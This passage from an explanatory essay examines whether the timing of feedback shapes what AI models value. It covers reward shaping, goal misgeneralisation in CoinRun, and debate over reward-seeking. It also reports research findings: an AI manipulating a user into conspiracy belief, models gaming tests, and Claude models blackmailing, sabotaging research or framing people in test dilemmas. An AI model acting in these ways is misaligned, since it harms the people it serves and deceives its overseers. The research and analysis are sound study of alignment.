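| Step grades | The model adds unnecessary steps | Use the lowest step score instead of the sum |
| Final results | The model follows long plans that the judge can't follow, including ones that distort the measurement | Reward each step by the judge's foresight, as in MONA |

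## Does timing change what a model comes to value?

Here, a model values something if it keeps acting to bring that thing about when the situation changes. This doesn't require feelings or an inner life. Suppose the coding agent learns to search for uses of a file before deleting it. If it values a working program, it will also take care with a database table in a project unlike any it trained on, whereas an agent that has only picked up a habit will search before deleting files but drop the table without checking what uses it. Both agents behave the same way in training, so we can distinguish them only by observing them in new situations.

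*Two notions of a goal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes between the target states that an agent's actions steer towards and the success metric used in training. Feedback and its timing are part of the success metric. It is an open question whether changing the feedback or its timing also changes the target states.

### When timing makes no difference

Praising an agent along the way, instead of only at the end, could change what it is best for the agent to do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out when this can't happen. Let Φ (phi), the potential, be any function that gives each situation a score, such as how close the task is to completion. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, the trainer adds the extra reward

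$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This can speed up or slow down learning, but it never changes which policy is best. Without further assumptions about the task, the only other change with this guarantee is rescaling all the rewards.

The proof rests on a cancellation. The agent gains each situation's potential on arriving and loses it on leaving, so over a run of T steps almost everything disappears:

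$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If a finished task has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every plan that begins in the same situation loses the same amount.

For example, suppose a task has three situations: the file is unchecked, the file is checked, or the task is finished. Their potentials are 1, 3 and 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

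| Step | Original reward | Extra reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the unchecked file and finish | 2 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 |
| Check the file | 0 | 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Finish after checking | 4 | 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3 | 1 |

Under the original rewards, deleting the file at once is worth 2 and checking first is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. With the extra reward, deleting is worth 1 and checking first is worth 1.7 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.6. Both values fall by 1, so checking first is still better by 1.6. But a myopic agent would have deleted the file under the original rewards, because checking earned nothing immediately. With the extra reward, it would check first, because the trainer has moved part of the final reward to an earlier step and checking now has the higher immediate reward.

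A badly chosen potential does the reverse. If the checked file had a potential of −3, checking would earn −3.7 and finishing afterwards would earn 7. The plan would still be worth 2.6, but the agent would have to take an early penalty before it could find that out.

A trainer who gives +2 for every check and never takes it back breaks the rule. If the agent can discard its findings and check again, it can earn 2 on every other step forever, which is worth about 10.5, compared with 5.6 for checking once and finishing. This loop is a positive circuit. Ng, Harada and Russell trace several well-known failures of extra rewards to violations of their formula.

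The theorem also explains why Jia and colleagues found that advantages are safe to use as step grades. An advantage is the reward plus an extra reward of this kind, where the potential is the policy's expected return. In the example with actions A and B, the two plans' totals, 0.225 and 0.525, are their true chances of success, 0.70 and 1, each minus 0.475.

### How human feedback breaks the condition

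The virtual dog experiment showed that people's praise depends partly on how the agent has behaved before, whereas a potential depends only on the situation.

Even steady praise can break the condition. With a discount factor of 0.99, praise of +0.5 per step corresponds to a potential of −50 in every state. This is harmless in a task that never ends. If the task ends, the finished state has a potential of 0, so the formula requires a reward of +50 on the final step. Removing the episodes, as Knox and Stone did, removes the need for that reward.

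The theorem concerns the best policy, which a model might reach only after unlimited training. Human feedback is finite, so real training stops earlier, and by then the timing of rewards has influenced what the model has tried. When several policies are equally good, the theorem doesn't determine which one the model will learn.

Finally, a person's knowledge or preferences may change between the start and the final judgment. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that judging at a different moment can then reverse which policy is best. In its example, an AI can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob objects at first, but exposure turns him into a believer who wants more. The table shows the scores for three exposures in a row.

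| Whose judgement counts | First exposure | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Bob at the end | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |
| Bob at the start | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |

If leaving Bob alone earns 0, training on his live or final judgements teaches the AI to convert him. Training on his initial judgement protects him, but it would keep him a believer if he had started as one. Hindsight helped the television buyers because the outcome corrected what the assistant had told them, but Bob's later judgement is itself a product of the AI's influence.

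Carroll and colleagues match TAMER to judgements made at each moment and standard RLHF to final judgements, though both matches are simplified. A myopic agent like TAMER's would leave Bob alone, because the first exposure reduces its reward by 100. But a myopic system also chooses clickbait, which pleases readers immediately and erodes their trust later, while a system that looks further ahead may not. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose judgement counts, and each either encouraged unwanted influence in some cases or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable policy.

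### Does reward strengthen what the model was already computing?

The shaping theorem is about which policy is best. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that this is the wrong place to look for a model's goals. The argument has three premises:

1. Reward is a tool for changing a network. It makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and nothing in this process installs reward itself as a goal.
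2. The changes build on what the network already computes. If a person rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the robot's network is processing the rubbish and the bin at the time, so training strengthens the parts that recognise rubbish and pick it up.
3. Parts that training has strengthened often enough go on to steer behaviour elsewhere. The robot will tend to tidy up, and it won't try to seize the reward button, because training never strengthened plans to obtain reward.

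If all three hold, timing could affect what a model values. A penalty on step 7 alone would change how the coding agent treats files that look unused. The same penalty spread over all 20 steps would also change how it opens folders and words its closing message.

However, the moment when the reward arrives doesn't matter by itself. In the training methods Turner has in mind, each step of a run changes the parameters θ by

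$$\Delta\theta_t = \alpha\, w_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here α is the learning rate, and the situation s and action a come from the record. The person's judgement affects the update only through w, the credit for that step. A mark of −1 on step 7 produces the same update whether someone gives it while watching live or a day later, provided the program applies it to the same model and the same record. Timing can matter only by changing which steps receive credit, how much they receive, or which runs take place.

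Turner also withdrew part of the second premise. The essay originally claimed that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 Turner added a note that this is not true in general and kept the weaker claim that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. An update can raise an action's probability through any parameters that affect it, including some that had little to do with the original choice. The network's computation at step 7 is therefore only a clue to what training will strengthen there.

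The third premise drew the most opposition. In the essay's comment section, Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, argued that a system that understands the world well will earn more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should favour reward-seeking over time. Turner answers that selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably accompanies it, such as clean rooms. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes without making this their main aim. Christiano considered the analogy weak evidence, because human brains do much more than search for rewarding behaviour.

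Steve Byrnes, another commenter, defended a softer claim that an agent won't *necessarily* pursue reward. Christiano replied that an agent would learn to pursue task completion instead of reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Byrnes answered that if the two go together in the agent's first few examples, it could come to pursue either or both. Lukas Finnveden objected that a model trained on human feedback can almost always do slightly better by working out what the person will rate highly.

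The size of the mismatch depends on when people judge. A rating given before the television arrives can reward a false claim, which favors a model that predicts approval. A rating given afterwards leaves a smaller mismatch. Christiano's argument therefore also implies that timing can affect a model's goals, though through a different mechanism from Turner's.

Turner's argument is weakest for language models. The essay covers methods that adjust a policy directly, and Turner wrote that he had not yet analysed what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has already been trained on a lot of text about reward and AI, so it may start with computations about reward that further training could strengthen.

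### Goals that fit the training but fail elsewhere

A model can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the right end.

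They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a different goal from the one it was supposed to learn. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment with 100,000 training levels. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the new levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% achieved by an agent that just moves and jumps to the right at random.

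Better-timed feedback could not have fixed this. Suppose a trainer had praised the agent at every step for getting closer to the coin. In the training levels, that was the same as getting closer to the right-hand end, so the agent would have earned the same praise for pursuing either goal. Both goals also lead to the best possible score in training, so the shaping theorem doesn't distinguish between them.

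More varied training levels helped. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere.

Timing could matter more when a task has useful intermediate steps. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, even though half the keys were useless. The researchers suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because it gives the agent more frequent signs of progress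 than opening chests.

A person watching live would probably praise the agent for picking up a key, which would make this signal even stronger. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy warn that rewards often mix what people want for its own sake with their beliefs about how to get it. The shaping formula would subtract the praise once the agent used the key or the game ended. But it guarantees only that the best policy for each game stays the same, and doesn't determine what an imperfectly trained agent will do when keys are plentiful.

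Nobody seems to have tested this prediction. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) comes close, using a game with a key, a locked door and a goal. A reward model based on a language model's judgements rewarded the agent for picking up the key and opening the door. The agent learned in a fraction of the time it needed when it was rewarded only for reaching the goal. The experiment measured how fast the agent learned but didn't test whether it would collect keys it didn't need.

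### Which alignment training carries over?

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines how far training in good behaviour transfers in language models. It reports tests of the company's models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests.

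The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, which reduced its rate of misbehavior only to 15%. Training on new responses that also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well reduced the rate to about 3%. Both sets of examples showed the right actions, so most of the further drop came from including the reasons.

Training on a larger set of these dilemmas, about 85 million tokens, cut the rate to about 1%. The researchers got the same improvement from 3 million tokens of ordinary conversations in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice. Without the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from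 65% to 19%.

Training on cases close to the test transferred less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas. Anthropic is still looking for better ways to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason the company increasingly needs interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

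Neither source tests timing. Kutasov and colleagues mostly trained on written examples, with no person rating the model during or after a run. Their results suggest that a developer who blocks the deletion at step 7 might teach the agent more by also explaining why, but the same would be true of an explanation added to the record the next day.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to vary only the timing of feedback and then measure how the model behaves in new situations. Knox and Stone found that robots that looked further ahead were better at getting around an obstacle, but they varied the discount factor. Liang and colleagues found that the effects of hindsight training carried over to tests of truthfulness, but they varied what the judge knew.

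Two other studies bear on this question indirectly. *LatentGym* (2026) varied how much feedback models received between related tasks during training. Models trained with standard feedback did better than those trained with full feedback, despite having less information. When the full-feedback models were given standard feedback, their score fell by 0.509 points, while the others' scores held up. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) proposes having a language model review an agent's finished runs and using its judgements to correct the agent's goal, but it does not compare this with live feedback.

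A decisive experiment would need to train a model on tasks where two goals coincide, then evaluate it on tasks where they conflict. For example, a coding agent could train on projects with automatic tests for every feature, so that passing the tests and keeping the program working require the same actions. It would then be evaluated on new projects where some features have no tests. An agent that had learned only to pass tests would often break those features, while one that values a working program would protect them.

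The researchers would randomly assign judges to five versions:

| Version | When judges rate | What they know | What a rating covers | Effect on the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live | During the run | The steps so far | One step | None |
| Replay, ending hidden | A day later | The steps so far | One step | None |
| Replay, ending known | A day later | The whole run and its result | One step | None |
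| Verdict | A day later | The whole run and its result | The whole run | None |
| Live with stops | During the run | The steps so far | One step | Judges can stop it |

Each row differs from at least one other in a single respect. Live ratings and replays with a hidden ending differ only in when people judge. Revealing the ending isolates the effect of knowing it, and replacing the step ratings with a verdict isolates the effect of how much behaviour each rating covers. Comparing the two live versions shows the effect of letting people stop a run. The first four versions can use the same runs, but the last needs its own because stopping a run changes what happens.

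The models should start from the same parameters and use the same training method. The researchers should compare them at equal success on fully tested projects, because otherwise a more skilful model could look like one with a better goal. They also need the score of an agent whose only goal is to pass tests, just as the 59.13% in CoinRun was hard to interpret without the 55.50%. Telling a 50% rate of broken features from a 60% rate would take about 390 test projects per model. The researchers would also need to train several models for each version, because two training runs of the same method can turn out differently.

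The first comparison could begin without training the model. If live judges and judges watching a replay with the ending hidden give the same ratings, the update formula must produce the same changes to the model. If their ratings differ, perhaps because live judges have less time to think, training would show whether the difference affects the model's goal. A second phase could update the model while people are still judging it, so that their standards can shift as it improves, as happened with the virtual dog.
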